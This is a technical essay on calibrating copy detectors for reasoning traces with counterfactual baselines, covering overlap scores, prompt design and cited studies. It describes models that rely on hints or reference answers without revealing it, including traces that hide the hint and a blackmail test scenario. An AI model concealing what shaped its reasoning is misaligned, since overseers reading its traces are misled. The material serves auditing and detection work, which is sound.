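# Counterfactual baselines for calibrating copy detectors on reasoning traces

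## Why shared wording does not by itself show copying

A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes while it works towards an answer. Developers read traces to check how a model reached its result, and collect them as data for training another model, the student, to reason. Sometimes the prompt of the model that wrote the trace included a source text, meaning a hint, a retrieved passage, a reference answer or a full reference solution. A copy detector is a program that searches the trace for the source text and produces an overlap score, which measures how much of the source text's wording appears in the trace.

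A copy detector's score rises when a model copies, but also when it solves a problem correctly on its own. Two people who do the same sum correctly will write down the same numbers, often in the same order and with some of the same words around them, without seeing each other's work. Calibrating the detector therefore requires counterfactual baselines, which are traces the same model produces on the same problem without being shown the source text. The threshold for flagging copying is set according to the scores of these traces.

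### Where models write with a source text in view

Written-out derivations are scarce but verified question-answer pairs are plentiful, so developers show a model both the question and the answer and ask for the reasoning in between. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) study this practice in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They took 10,000 user queries from LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbots, and had a large model, Qwen3-Max, draft and refine a reference answer to each. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, then wrote traces with the answer in view. One trace in the paper includes the remark that the thinking "aligns perfectly with the structure and content of the assistant's provided response". That remark makes it clear, without a detector, that the model had seen the answer, but a trace without such a slip is harder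 to judge.

*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that STaR, a 2022 method that trains a model on its own traces, already tied those traces to answers from outside the model.

*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. Its source texts are made from the recorded actions of a stronger model and vary in how much they reveal. The fullest version lists every tool call with its arguments, while a sparser version lists only the names of the tools. The hint version is a summary of a successful run, which the model in training writes for its own later use. As teacher, the model then writes traces with one of these texts in its prompt. As student, the same model learns from those traces without the text.

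On-policy self-distillation looks similar, but in the version that *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) introduced, the student writes the trace from a prompt that contains only the problem. The teacher is the same model with the reference solution added to its prompt. It writes nothing. At each position in the student's trace, it gives its own probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and training moves the student's probabilities towards these. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) illustrates the teacher's prompt with a toy case: the question "What is 3 × 4?", the answer 12, and an instruction to read the solution and then reason independently. The reference answer therefore reaches the student only through the teacher's probabilities, as *Leaky Students* (2026) sets out, and the student is never directly trained to reproduce it. This matters for an audit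 because, however closely the student's trace matches the solution, the student did not copy it from its prompt. Repeated training may still have taught the student that solution.

In retrieval, the usual case, a search component fetches a passage and adds it to the prompt, and the model reasons with it. The developer wants the model to use the passage, and the finished product will also have a search component. Copying becomes a problem only when someone reuses the traces to train a student model that must answer without searching.

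Source texts also vary widely in length. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, built six versions of the reference for each of 5,319 mathematical problems, all ending in the same answer. Their average length ranges from 13 tokens for the bare answer to 4,916 for the complete trace. A correct trace will almost always repeat a source text that contains only the right answer, so a high overlap score with such a short text is very weak evidence of copying.

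### Why a data auditor cares

Peng and colleagues describe a mismatch between two distributions. The training traces come from P(R | Q, A), the distribution of reasoning R given the question Q and the answer A, but in use the student sees only the question and has to produce reasoning from P(R | Q). A writer who knows the answer can reason directly to it, and a student trained on many such traces may learn to write just as confidently when it doesn't know the answer. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) raises the same worry about self-distillation, where the teacher's token-by-token targets may depend on facts that the student cannot recover from the question. Robert and Qader borrow a rule of thumb from robotics that extra information is safe in training if the student can reconstruct it from what it will see in use.

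Some measurements support this, with reservations. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on traces that a larger model had written with the answers in view. Its score fell from 70.0 to 33.3 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and from 58.1 to 49.5 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that part of the fall has nothing to do with visible answers, since the training data contained little mathematics at that level. Comparing different ways of writing the traces is more informative. Prompting the larger model to lay out an abstract plan first reduced the answer's measured influence on the trace, and Qwen3-8B trained on those traces scored 40.0 on AIME and 53.2 on GPQA-Diamond. Both gains are small, amounting to two of AIME's 30 questions and about seven of GPQA-Diamond's 198.

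There is also evidence that traces written from answers are less useful for training than traces written in the ordinary way. Peng and colleagues compared the two on a subset of 16,000 queries. A strong model wrote the ordinary traces, and the best of three attempts was kept. Students trained on these traces scored 46.7 on ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, against 44.0 for students trained on traces from the plain answer-visible prompt.

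An auditor wants to know which traces in a collection rely on a source text. Li and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases reasoning data report where the traces came from. Such a record would establish that the source text was in the prompt, but not what the model did with it, so the auditor also has to examine the trace. Missing a copy leaves it in the training data, while a false alarm removes a sound derivation, most often on easy problems where all good solutions look alike.

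### One problem, two traces

A simple arithmetic problem asks how many pencils each classroom gets if a school buys 14 boxes of 12 pencils and shares them equally among 8 classrooms. The table shows a reference solution and two traces from the same model. The model wrote Trace A with the reference solution in its prompt and Trace B without it.

| Reference solution | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
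| | We want the pencils per classroom. | First find how many pencils there are. |
| 14 × 12 = 168 pencils in total. | 14 × 12 = 168 pencils in total. | 14 × 12 = 168 pencils in total. |
| 168 ÷ 8 = 21. | 168 ÷ 8 = 21. | 168 ÷ 8 = 21. |
| Check: 21 × 8 = 168. | Check: 21 × 8 = 168. | |
| Each classroom gets 21 pencils. | Each classroom gets 21 pencils. | Each classroom gets 21 pencils. |

Suppose the model did transcribe the solution in Trace A. A crude overlap score counts how many of the four reference lines appear word for word. Trace A scores 4 and Trace B scores 3. A detector that flags any trace with three or more matching lines would flag both as copied, although the model could not have copied anything in Trace B.

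Trace A is an exposed trace and Trace B is a baseline trace because only Trace A's prompt included the source text. An auditor can confirm this from the generation records without reading either trace.

A model copies when it reproduces wording or values *because* they were in the prompt. Exposure alone does not establish this, because a model could ignore the solution in its prompt, do the arithmetic itself, and still produce another trace that matches Trace A line for line. Copying can also be partial. Within a single trace, the model can work out the multiplication itself and copy the check from the reference.

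A model can also rely on the source text without repeating any of it. Suppose that with the solution in view it writes, "Eight classrooms share fourteen boxes, so each gets one box and three quarters of another. That makes a dozen pencils and nine more." The reasoning is correct, contains no reference line, and scores 0. Yet the model may have chosen this route, or dropped a wrong one, because it could see that the result had to be 21. Source reliance covers any effect of the source text on the trace, so copying is one form of it. Peng and colleagues found that telling a model to hide the answer slightly lowered word overlap but increased the answer's influence on how the trace unfolded, so a low score does not show that the model reasoned independently of the source.

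In Trace B, the model independently reached the same wording and values as the reference, which it had not seen. This match is expected because the obvious first step in the problem is to multiply 14 by 12, which gives 168.

### How much overlap to expect anyway

To judge whether Trace A shows copying, an auditor therefore needs to know how much it would have overlapped with the reference solution if the model had not seen that solution. The auditor can estimate this counterfactual overlap by having the same model attempt the same problem many times without the reference solution, then scoring each attempt against the solution in the same way as Trace A.

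In practice, the overlap without exposure is far from zero. Peng and colleagues used a word-overlap score that runs from 0 to 100 and leaves out any answer word already present in the question. Traces that their model wrote without seeing the answer still averaged 5.7. Across their four main ways of writing traces with the answer in view, the median average score was 12.8. The unexposed average was therefore almost half of a typical exposed score. Most of the requests were open-ended, so two good responses could differ a great deal. The share would presumably be larger on a pencil problem.

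The same reasoning has changed conclusions about training. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B by self-distillation with a complete reference trace in the teacher's prompt, and its score on held-out problems rose by 2.38 percentage points. When they repeated the training without a reference, the score rose by 1.80. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on the reference, and the remaining 0.6 points was too small to distinguish from zero. At an early checkpoint of SmolLM3-3B, however, the complete trace added 2 points over training without a reference. The size of the baseline depends on the model, so it has to be measured.

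Back to the pencils, with invented numbers. Suppose that the model makes 100 attempts without the reference solution, and the auditor counts matching lines.

| Matching lines | Baseline traces out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 25 |
| 3 | 60 |
| 4 | 3 |

These counts estimate the null distribution, which is the distribution of overlap scores expected without copying. Trace B's score of 3 is the most common result in it, and Trace A's score of 4 is unusual but does occur.

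The false positive rate is the share of independent traces that the detector flags. Here the rate is 63% if the detector flags every trace with three or more matching lines, and 3% if it flags only traces with all four. The auditor wants to know how likely it is that a flagged trace was copied, which also depends on how common copying is among the traces being checked. The 3% rate therefore doesn't mean that Trace A has a 3% chance of being independent.

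Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 traces on problems like this one, and prevalence, the share of traces that were copied, is 10%. Then 100 traces are copied and 900 are independent. Assume that the independent traces score like the baseline traces above, and that the model reproduced all four lines in 80 of the copied ones. The four-line rule then flags 80 of the 100 copied traces, so its recall, the share of copied traces it flags, is 80%. The rule also flags 3% of the independent traces, which is 27. Its precision, the share of flagged traces that were copied, is 80 out of 107, or about 75%.

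Loosening the rule to three lines might raise recall to 95%, but it would also flag 567 independent traces, and precision would fall to about 14%. Precision can also fall sharply under the original four-line rule if copying is rare. If only 10 of 1,000 traces are copied, the rule catches 8 of them and flags about 30 independent ones, so roughly four in five flagged traces are not copies.

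## Overlap scores and what raises them without copying

Counting identical lines is too crude for real traces, because one changed word stops a line from matching. Researchers who study text reuse compare smaller pieces of text. Their scores differ in how long a shared piece must be and whether its position matters.

The pencil problem shows how the main scores work. In full, it reads: "A school buys 14 boxes of 12 pencils and shares them equally among 8 classrooms. Find how many pencils each classroom gets." The table pairs a shortened source text with a baseline trace, so none of the overlap between them comes from copying.

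| Source text | Baseline trace |
|---|---|
| 14 × 12 = 168 pencils in total. 168 ÷ 8 = 21. Each classroom gets 21 pencils. | There are 14 × 12 = 168 pencils. For 8 classrooms, 168 ÷ 8 = 21, so each one gets 21 pencils. |

If the auditor ignores capitals, commas and full stops and counts each word, number and symbol as one token, the source text has 18 tokens and the trace has 22.

### Four scores on one pair

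An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. N-gram coverage is the share of the source text that reappears in the trace in runs of some minimum length L. The formula, from Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, amounts to this:

coverage = source tokens inside a shared run of at least L tokens ÷ all source tokens

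The pencil texts share a run of six tokens ("14 × 12 = 168 pencils"), one of five ("168 ÷ 8 = 21") and one of three ("gets 21 pencils"). With L = 3, coverage is 14/18, or 0.78. With L = 5, the shortest run no longer counts and coverage is 11/18, or 0.61. With L = 7, none of the runs count and coverage is zero.

The longest common substring is the longest unbroken run that the two texts share. Here it is six words long, or 21 characters counting the spaces between them. Hallinan and colleagues do not divide this length by the length of the text. To test whether a document had been part of a model's training data, they showed the model the first half, had it write many continuations, and used both scores to compare these with the real second half.

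Coverage usually worked better than the longest common substring. For Tülu-65B, a chat model, a document from its fine-tuning data had an 85% chance of scoring higher than one from outside it on coverage, and an 80% chance on the longest common substring. Hallinan and colleagues suggest that coverage does better because it adds up several matches and takes length into account. The longest common substring was slightly ahead for one model on book excerpts, so it may still suit cases where a model copies one long block.

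ROUGE-L, which researchers first used to grade machine-written summaries, allows gaps. It uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order. Mueller, Görge and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs and Memorization*, define it by working backwards through the texts. If the last words agree, keep that word and step back in both texts. If they differ, drop the last word of one text or the other, whichever leads to the longer result. For the pencil texts the subsequence has 15 tokens, which is every source token except "in", "total" and "classroom". ROUGE-L usually combines the subsequence's share of the source text with its share of the trace:

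ROUGE-L = 2 × subsequence length ÷ (source tokens + trace tokens) = 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75

The word-overlap score of Peng and colleagues ignores order altogether. Besides source words that already appear in the question, it leaves out function words such as "in". It then weights the remaining words by their rarity and sums over them:

word overlap = Σ weight × (smaller of the word's counts in trace and source) ÷ Σ weight × (word's count in source)

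Because the score uses the smaller count, repeating a word more often in the trace than in the source does not raise it. Peng and colleagues call the score a recall because it measures how much of the source's vocabulary appears in the trace, which is different from a detector's recall.

In the pencil source text, the question filter removes 14, 12, 8, "pencils", "classroom" and "gets". If the auditor also leaves out "in", "each" and the arithmetic signs, 168 and 21 remain twice each and "total" remains once. A common weight for a word is log(N/n), where N is the number of texts in a collection and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose that among 1,000 reference answers, one contains 168, ten contain 21 and a hundred contain "total". With base-10 logarithms, the weights are 3, 2 and 1, and the score is (6 + 4) ÷ (6 + 4 + 1), or 0.91.

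The next table gives all four scores for this pair, then shows them again after two changes unrelated to copying. In the first, both texts open by repeating the question. In the second, the trace has `14*12=168` without spaces, which the software treats as a single token because it splits text at spaces.

| Score | As written | Question repeated in both | Equation without spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
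| Coverage, L = 5 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Longest common substring (words) | 6 | 22 | 5 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Word overlap of Peng and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.64 |

All of these scores depend on shared tokens, so they miss a thorough paraphrase, which embedding similarity can detect. A separate model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the auditor measures the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, u · v ÷ (|u| |v|). In a 2023 check for overlap between a set of coding exercises and a benchmark, n-gram matching failed to find similar programs, but a distance between embeddings found pairs that did much the same thing in different code.

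Two correct solutions to the same problem mean much the same thing, so their embeddings can be similar even when neither was copied. Peng and colleagues sampled five traces per query without showing the model the answer, then measured the distance between the traces' embeddings. For a small number of queries, the distance was close to zero. If the source text solves one of these problems the same way the traces do, all five will look very similar to it. Embedding similarity is therefore more useful for choosing traces to read closely than as evidence that a model copied.

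### What raises the scores in independent traces

Many traces and many reference solutions begin by restating the problem. This affects the longest common substring most, because the restated question can be the longest run the two texts share, and that run alone determines the score. In the table, restatement raises the score from 6 to 22. The question filter of Peng and colleagues removes this effect, but it leaves no words to compare when a reference answer only repeats one of the options in a multiple-choice question. Peng and colleagues set the score to zero in that case, so a copied answer and an independent one score the same.

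Standard phrases are usually short, so they raise coverage most when L is small. "Let x be the number of" is six tokens long and could open thousands of unrelated solutions. A larger L excludes most such phrases but helps less with notation. In LaTeX, a markup language for mathematics, one half is written `\frac{1}{2}`. If the software treats every bracket as a separate token, that is seven tokens, and any two solutions that contain it share a 7-gram.

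When a problem has only one sensible method, the word-overlap score of Peng and colleagues is the one most easily raised without copying. In the pencil example, removing the question's words leaves mostly 168 and 21, which any correct trace that takes the obvious route will contain. Equal weights would give the trace a score of 4/5, or 0.80, but the rarity weights raise it to 0.91 because 168 is rare across the collection. Rarity is reasonable evidence of copying for open-ended requests like those Peng and colleagues used, but in arithmetic, a number that is rare elsewhere in the collection can be unavoidable in one problem.

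Short answers push the scores to extremes. If the source text is just "21", every correct trace that states its answer has a word overlap of 1, and a coverage of 1 if L = 1. With any larger L, coverage is zero. ROUGE-L is close to zero for any long trace because it divides by the combined length of both texts, so a 500-token trace would score 0.004. The longest common substring cannot exceed one word. Word overlap and single-token coverage are therefore the scores most likely to be high without copying.

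Longer traces have more chances to match the source. ROUGE-L is especially affected because its subsequence can pick up single source tokens from anywhere in the trace, as long as they are in order. Dividing by the length of both texts offsets this, but dividing by the source length alone does not. Word overlap also grows with length. In Peng and colleagues' data, it rose by about 1.1 points out of 100 for every 100 tokens of trace, although they measured this on traces written with the answer in view.

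### How earlier work dealt with chance matches

Citron and Ginsparg (2014), in *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus*, compared about 757,000 articles on arXiv, a repository of research papers. After removing the reference lists and any quotations they could identify, they compared 7-grams (sequences of seven words), partly because shorter phrases are so common. For example, "this paper is organized as follows" appears in tens of thousands of the articles.

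Some 7-grams are also stock phrases, so they discarded any that appeared in articles by at least four sets of authors with no member in common. This removed about 4% of the stored 7-grams, including copyright notices and text from conference templates. Requiring separate authors matters because a group that copies a passage once may reuse it in many later papers, and a plain count of papers would then make the passage look like a stock phrase.

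An auditor could adapt this rule by treating unrelated problems as the separate groups. A 7-gram that appears in baseline traces on four unrelated problems is probably a stock phrase. But the rule would not filter out "14 × 12 = 168 pencils in", because that run is common only among solutions to one problem. Traces could therefore still overlap because a problem has only one sensible method.

The arXiv comparison had a similar problem with theorems, which mathematicians routinely restate. To reduce such false positives, Citron and Ginsparg also set a minimum overlap when they looked for habitual copying. Two articles with an author in common had to share 100 of the remaining 7-grams, or about 35 sentences. Articles with no common author had to share 20, or about seven sentences, because overlap between them was much rarer.

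Mueller and colleagues asked seven chat models to recite passages from 40 books and counted only matches longer than 160 characters. They took this threshold from a German copyright law, which presumes under certain conditions that users of online platforms may reproduce up to 160 characters of a work. The threshold also seemed high enough to exclude chance matches, because earlier work on newspaper articles had found none longer than about 100 characters. They checked that their copies of the books contained no licence notices or standard headers, and they did not count text that a model had repeated from the prompt.

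The 2023 check of coding exercises looked for 13-grams, or runs of 13 words, shared with benchmark problems. Four problems had one in common with at least one exercise, and all four were false positives. In one case, both texts explained that the frequency of an integer is the number of times it appears in a list. Two texts that define the same thing can share 13 words in a row without copying.

These cut-offs do not carry over to reasoning traces, where they can both miss copying and flag independent traces. The whole pencil source text is 77 characters long, so a model could copy all of it and stay well below the 160-character limit. If a source text and an independent trace both restate the 123-character question, they share a longer run than any of the chance matches in newspaper text, and many problems are longer.

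The underlying difference is freedom of wording. Two novelists or reporters rarely write the same long sentence by chance, whereas a mathematical problem determines many of the tokens in its solution. Hallinan and colleagues rely on that freedom when they judge a model unlikely to accurately reproduce a document it was not trained on, and so they find it attractive to take the highest score among many continuations. Taking the highest score would be a mistake with a pencil problem. In the previous section's invented counts, three of 100 baseline traces matched all four lines of the reference solution, so the highest score would be a perfect match.

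He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, tested methods for stopping models from reciting novels. One of their measures was ROUGE-L above a cut-off of 0.4, which the independent pencil trace easily exceeds with 0.75. Their way of setting the bottom of the scale is more useful here. They also scored a "safe" model, whose training data contained only public-domain and openly licensed text. If m is the score under some method, m_r the score of the ordinary model and m_s the score of the safe one, then

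reduction in copying = (m_r − m) ÷ (m_r − m_s)

A method gets the top score if it reduces overlap to the safe model's level, even if that level is above zero. An auditor of traces uses the baseline traces in place of the safe model.

### Preparing the texts for scoring

Before scoring, the auditor should normalise capitals, spacing and notation across the texts, so that ×, an asterisk and the LaTeX command `\times` all match, and so do 1,000 and 1000. In the table above, missing spaces in one equation cut coverage from 0.61 to 0.28 although the mathematics was the same. Punctuation needs more care in mathematics than in prose, because deleting every full stop turns 2.1 into 21. If both texts may restate the question, the auditor should remove the question from both, along with any fixed wording from the prompt.

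Looser matching finds more disguised copies but also more innocent overlap. Mueller and colleagues let a match continue past a single changed word if the two words before it agreed. This gave them 52.5% more matches, and the doubtful ones they checked by hand were all genuine reproductions. When they allowed two changed words in a row, false matches appeared. False matches may start at a different point with traces, and scores from baseline traces will show where.

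The auditor must score exposed and baseline traces by the same procedure, including the source text they are compared with, the value of L, the word weights and any limit on trace length. Otherwise the scoring can create a difference that looks like copying. For example, if the auditor standardises notation only in the exposed traces, two identical pencil traces could score 0.61 and 0.28.

Building the list of stock phrases from exposed traces can cause the filter to delete evidence of copying. If every hint in a collection contains the same sentence and the model often copies it, that sentence will look like a stock phrase. The auditor can avoid this by building the list from baseline traces and applying it to both groups.

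Normalising notation can remove evidence of copying. A model that normally writes an asterisk for multiplication may switch to × because the source text uses it, and standardising the signs hides the switch. An auditor who wants to keep that evidence can score notation separately, again in both groups.

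## Generating traces with and without the source text

A difference in overlap between the exposed traces and the baseline traces is due to the source text only if nothing else changed, but removing a text from a prompt often changes other things too.

An auditor checking an existing collection already has exposed traces, but it is still worth generating a few new ones. If the new traces score differently from those in the collection, the auditor probably has the wrong model version or settings, and the baseline traces would be wrong for the same reason.

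### The procedure

1. Fix the model version, the problem, the instructions and the sampling settings. The settings include the temperature (how random the choice of each token is), the limit on length, and whether the model's thinking mode is on, in which it reasons at length before answering.
2. Write one prompt template with a slot for the source text.
3. Fill the slot with the source text in the exposed arm. In the baseline arm, leave it empty or fill it with a substitute text. Change nothing else.
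4. Draw several traces per problem in each arm.
5. Score the traces in both arms against the source text, even if the baseline prompt contained some other text.
6. Keep every trace, including wrong and unfinished ones, and record why it ended.

Several traces are needed because a model can match one line of the pencil solution in one attempt and three in the next. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) drew 100 answers per question with a hint and 100 without. More baseline traces also allow for a smaller p-value, which is the chance of a score at least this high without copying.

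The instructions are easy to change by accident. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, print the prompts they used with and without a reference solution. Only the prompt with the solution includes instructions not to copy or paraphrase it, to explore different approaches, and to backtrack if something fails. If an auditor generated traces with these two prompts, the arms would differ in the advice as well as the solution, and a model that explores more approaches writes a longer trace with more chances to match. The auditor should keep general advice in both prompts and remove from the one without the solution only the sentences that make no sense there.

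A difference in thinking mode can also confound the comparison. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, began with a training recipe in which the teacher had thinking mode on and the student had it off. With Qwen3-1.7B, the student improved even when the teacher saw only the problem, without the solution. Some of the gain that people had credited to the solution could therefore have come from the difference in mode.

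### What to put in the slot

The substitute text determines which effects of the source text the comparison cancels out. The table gives an example of each kind of substitute for the pencil problem. The wrong answer replaces a source text that is just "21", and the others replace the full solution.

| Substitute text | Pencil example | What both arms then have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | The problem and the general instructions |
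| Neutral filler | 18 words about a school library | A block of text of the same length |
| Another problem's solution | 9 × 15 = 135 apples in total. 135 ÷ 5 = 27. Each basket gets 27 apples. | A worked solution, with its notation and layout |
| Wrong answer in the same format | 27 | A supposed answer to this problem |
| Abstract hint | Find the total, then share it equally. | The method |

Leaving the source text's slot in the prompt empty is the simplest baseline and the closest to the prompts a student model will get in use. Peng and colleagues used it for their unexposed traces. With this baseline, the comparison includes every effect of the source text, even those unrelated to its content. For example, a model shown any tidy solution may start to write tidily, and tidy solutions resemble each other.

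Replacing the source text with neutral filler of equal length shows whether a longer prompt alone changes the scores. Truly neutral filler is hard to write, because a model given a passage about a school library and a problem about pencils may spend part of its trace trying to connect the two. Testing filler on a sample of problems is probably enough. If the scores match those from prompts with the source text slot left empty, length is not a concern for that model.

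Showing the model another problem's solution controls for the effect of having any worked solution in view. If the model switches from an asterisk to × whether it sees the pencil solution or the apple solution, the × is not evidence that it took anything specific from the pencil solution. Shrestha and Tessier shuffled the solutions so that no problem kept its own. For science problems, they shuffled within each subject, so a chemistry problem got the solution to another chemistry problem.

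The substitute can overlap with the source text, so the auditor should score it too. The apple solution shares no numbers with the pencil solution, and its coverage is zero with L = 3. But eight of its 18 tokens ("×", "=", "in", "total", "÷", "=", "each", "gets") appear in the same order in the pencil solution, which gives a ROUGE-L of 16/36, or 0.44. A model that copied the apple solution word for word would seem to overlap with the pencil solution, which would raise the baseline and hide real copying.

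A wrong answer in the prompt is useful because a model is unlikely to reach it independently. Suppose that 30 of 100 traces end with 27 pencils per classroom when the prompt gives 27 as the answer, and none do when the slot is empty. The only plausible explanation is that the prompt influenced those 30 traces. To detect this influence, the auditor has to count the traces that end with 27 as well as score all the traces against the true source text. The count may understate how often the model would copy a right answer, since a model that checks the arithmetic will reject 27 and accept the correct answer, 21.

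An abstract hint reveals the source text's method but not its wording or numbers. Traces written with the hint will probably overlap with the source text more than those written with an empty slot, because more of them use the same method. If traces written with the full source text score even higher, the shared method does not explain the increase. But a model that follows the hint is relying on part of the source text, so the hinted traces should supplement the ordinary baseline, not replace it.

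Hints can also leak the solution. Shrestha and Tessier had Qwen3-32B write three to five bullet points from each problem and its solution, with instructions not to reveal the answer. They still had to remove 55 of the 4,953 hints because they gave the answer away. Their filter checked for the answer and for the LaTeX command that puts a box around it, so it would have missed a distinctive phrase from the solution. An auditor should score each hint against the source text before using it.

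Hints can vary in how abstract they are. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a full solution with a named strategy, a method-independent framing, the problem's category, and the bare answer. An auditor could generate traces with each of these and see at which level the overlap begins to rise.

### Reference solutions

Most of the recent experiments with substitute texts come from on-policy self-distillation, where only the teacher's prompt includes the solution. These studies measured how accurate the student became, not how much its traces overlapped with the solution. But they do show how much a model's behaviour can change when its prompt contains a text with no information about the problem.

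Giving the teacher another problem's solution can raise scores more than giving it the right one. With Qwen3-8B, Ichihara and colleagues raised the score on AIME 2025 from 21.0 to 32.2 with the right solution and to 42.9 with another problem's. Shrestha and Tessier found the same order on the same competition, with scores of 19.7 for the untrained model, 49.2 with the right solution and 61.7 with another problem's. But when they trained the two smaller Qwen3 models on science problems, another problem's solution was no better than the right one on any of the three science benchmarks.

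When the reference was a bare answer, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with an answer of the same format from another problem. Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.67 points with the wrong answer, 1.80 with no reference and 2.41 with the right answer. The margins of error are about ±1.6 points, so these gains are hard to tell apart.

Ichihara and colleagues also found that two ways of withholding the solution can give opposite results. On AIME 2024, the untrained Qwen3-4B scored 23.2. The student's score fell to 1.2 when the teacher saw only the problem, but rose to 31.5 when the teacher saw another problem's solution. Physics solutions, however, lowered accuracy on mathematics and caused many students' answers to repeat endlessly. An auditor who reports only that the baseline traces were "written without the source text" therefore omits important information about what the prompt contained instead.

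Researchers must also choose how to label the substitute solution. Ichihara and colleagues told the teacher that the solution belonged to a different problem and was not a hint. Shrestha and Tessier put the other solution in the usual slot, under a line presenting it as the solution to the current problem. This second method keeps the prompts identical apart from the solution, but the model writing the trace may spend several lines on why the solution doesn't match the problem. An accurate label avoids this but changes the instructions. Trying both on a few dozen problems would show whether the choice affects the overlap scores.

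Shrestha and Tessier's other measurements show that a similarity score can be misleading without a control. They compared the changes in the student's token probabilities during training with the two directions in which the teacher was pulling, one due to the reference and one due to everything else. For a thinking teacher on mathematics, these directions accounted for 94% of the squared change, but directions rebuilt from a different problem and its solution accounted for 96%. The 94% alone is therefore not good evidence that the student had learned from this teacher's view of the problem.

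### Hints

A hint is usually too short to share long runs of text with a trace, so an auditor has to count how often a particular phrase or value appears. Macar and colleagues used hints such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. The word "professor" will hardly ever appear in baseline traces, but the letter B will appear in many of them, because a model often discusses every option in a multiple-choice question. The auditor should count the two separately, since a single score would mix weak evidence with strong.

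The experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Each hint favoured a wrong option. Macar and colleagues compared the 100 answers with the hint to the 100 without it, and selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of answers that matched it by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked by hand one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. A detector that searches for the hint's wording would find nothing in these traces, although hints had influenced the model on these questions.

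They then tested where in the trace the influence lay. They put the first sentence of each trace into a prompt with the same question but no hint, and had the model continue from there 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then three, and so on to the end. The model reached the hinted answer more often as they included more of the trace, and the increase was usually gradual rather than coming from any one sentence.

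An auditor of copying could use the same technique to account for overlap that follows from earlier copying. Suppose a model copies "14 × 12 = 168 pencils in total" from the reference solution. Almost any sensible continuation will divide 168 by 8 and get 21, so the later lines match the solution even if the model worked them out. The auditor can have the model continue from the copied line without the solution in its prompt and see how much of the later overlap still occurs. These continued traces do not belong in the baseline arm, because their opening comes from an exposed trace.

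The 40 questions are not typical, because Macar and colleagues chose them for having hints that worked. They cite earlier research in which more than 80% of hints failed to change the model's response. With 100 answers per arm, a hint with no effect could also pass the 10-point test by chance up to about 7% of the time. An auditor who selects problems because the two arms differ should therefore draw new traces before measuring the difference, since the estimate will otherwise be too high.

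Hints can also change the style of a trace. Across all the traces, the word "Wait", which reasoning models often use to begin a correction, was 30% less common when the model had seen a hint. A model that corrects itself less may write shorter traces, which affects scores that depend on length. The auditor should therefore compare trace lengths as well as scores.

Replacing a suspicious line in an exposed trace with a neutral one and having the model continue doesn't reliably show what the model would have written, even if it takes less compute than generating new traces. Macar and colleagues found that such edits often fail. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or an alternative into traces from a scenario where models considered blackmail. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces had no visible effect on the surrounding text in 24% to 28% of cases, compared with 11% for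 sentences that the model itself had generated at that point.

### Retrieved passages

A retrieved passage often contains the answer along with much else, and the model is supposed to use it, so it is hard to decide how much of the overlap between the passage and the model's output the passage explains. *The Copy Ceiling* (O'Hare, 2026) tested this on a system that looks up entries in a collection of 8,146 linked concepts and adds an extract of up to 1,500 tokens to the prompt. O'Hare generated 510 questions from the links, such as what a concept requires or which category it belongs to, and put them to ten models. He calls the share of correct names that appeared in the answer "recall", but this is different from a copy detector's recall, and he measured it on answers, not reasoning traces.

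| What O'Hare scored | Recall of correct names |
|---|---|
| The models' answers without the passage | 0.265 |
| The models' answers with the passage | about 0.92 |
| The passage itself, copied word for word | 0.964 |

The unaided score of 0.265 is the counterfactual baseline. Some of it comes from the questions, since the question text alone scores 0.037. O'Hare calls the score for the copied passage the copy ceiling, although a model could exceed it by adding a correct name from memory. None of the ten models did. The gain from 0.265 to 0.92 is less impressive than it looks, because a program with no understanding of the question would have scored slightly higher by returning the whole passage.

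The models may have done more than copy. O'Hare gives the example of a passage stating that Project A uses Module B and that Module B requires Component C. A model asked which component Project A needs has to follow both links, but the name "Component C" is already in the passage, so the answer gets the same score whether the model reasoned it out or copied it. An auditor of traces faces the same limit, and should use the score of a verbatim copy to mark the top of the scale, not as proof that a model whose trace scores that high copied.

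The numbers come from a single author's study of one system. Language models wrote almost all of the collection under his direction, and he derived the questions from the same links that supplied the passages, so a high copy score was almost guaranteed. The score fell from 0.964 to 0.328 when he reworded the questions to avoid the collection's vocabulary, because the search then often returned the wrong entries. In an audit, the source text is therefore the passage the search returned for a given trace, not the one it should have returned.

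O'Hare also tried substitute passages on 57 questions from his separate test of answer quality. He measured how many of each question's key terms remained in the prompt.

| Passage in the prompt | Share of key terms it contained |
|---|---|
| The retrieved passage | 0.86 |
| The same passage with its sentences shuffled | 0.86 |
| The same passage with its main names masked | 0.18 |
| The passage for a different question | 0.29 |
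| Random sections from the collection, at equal length | 0.17 |

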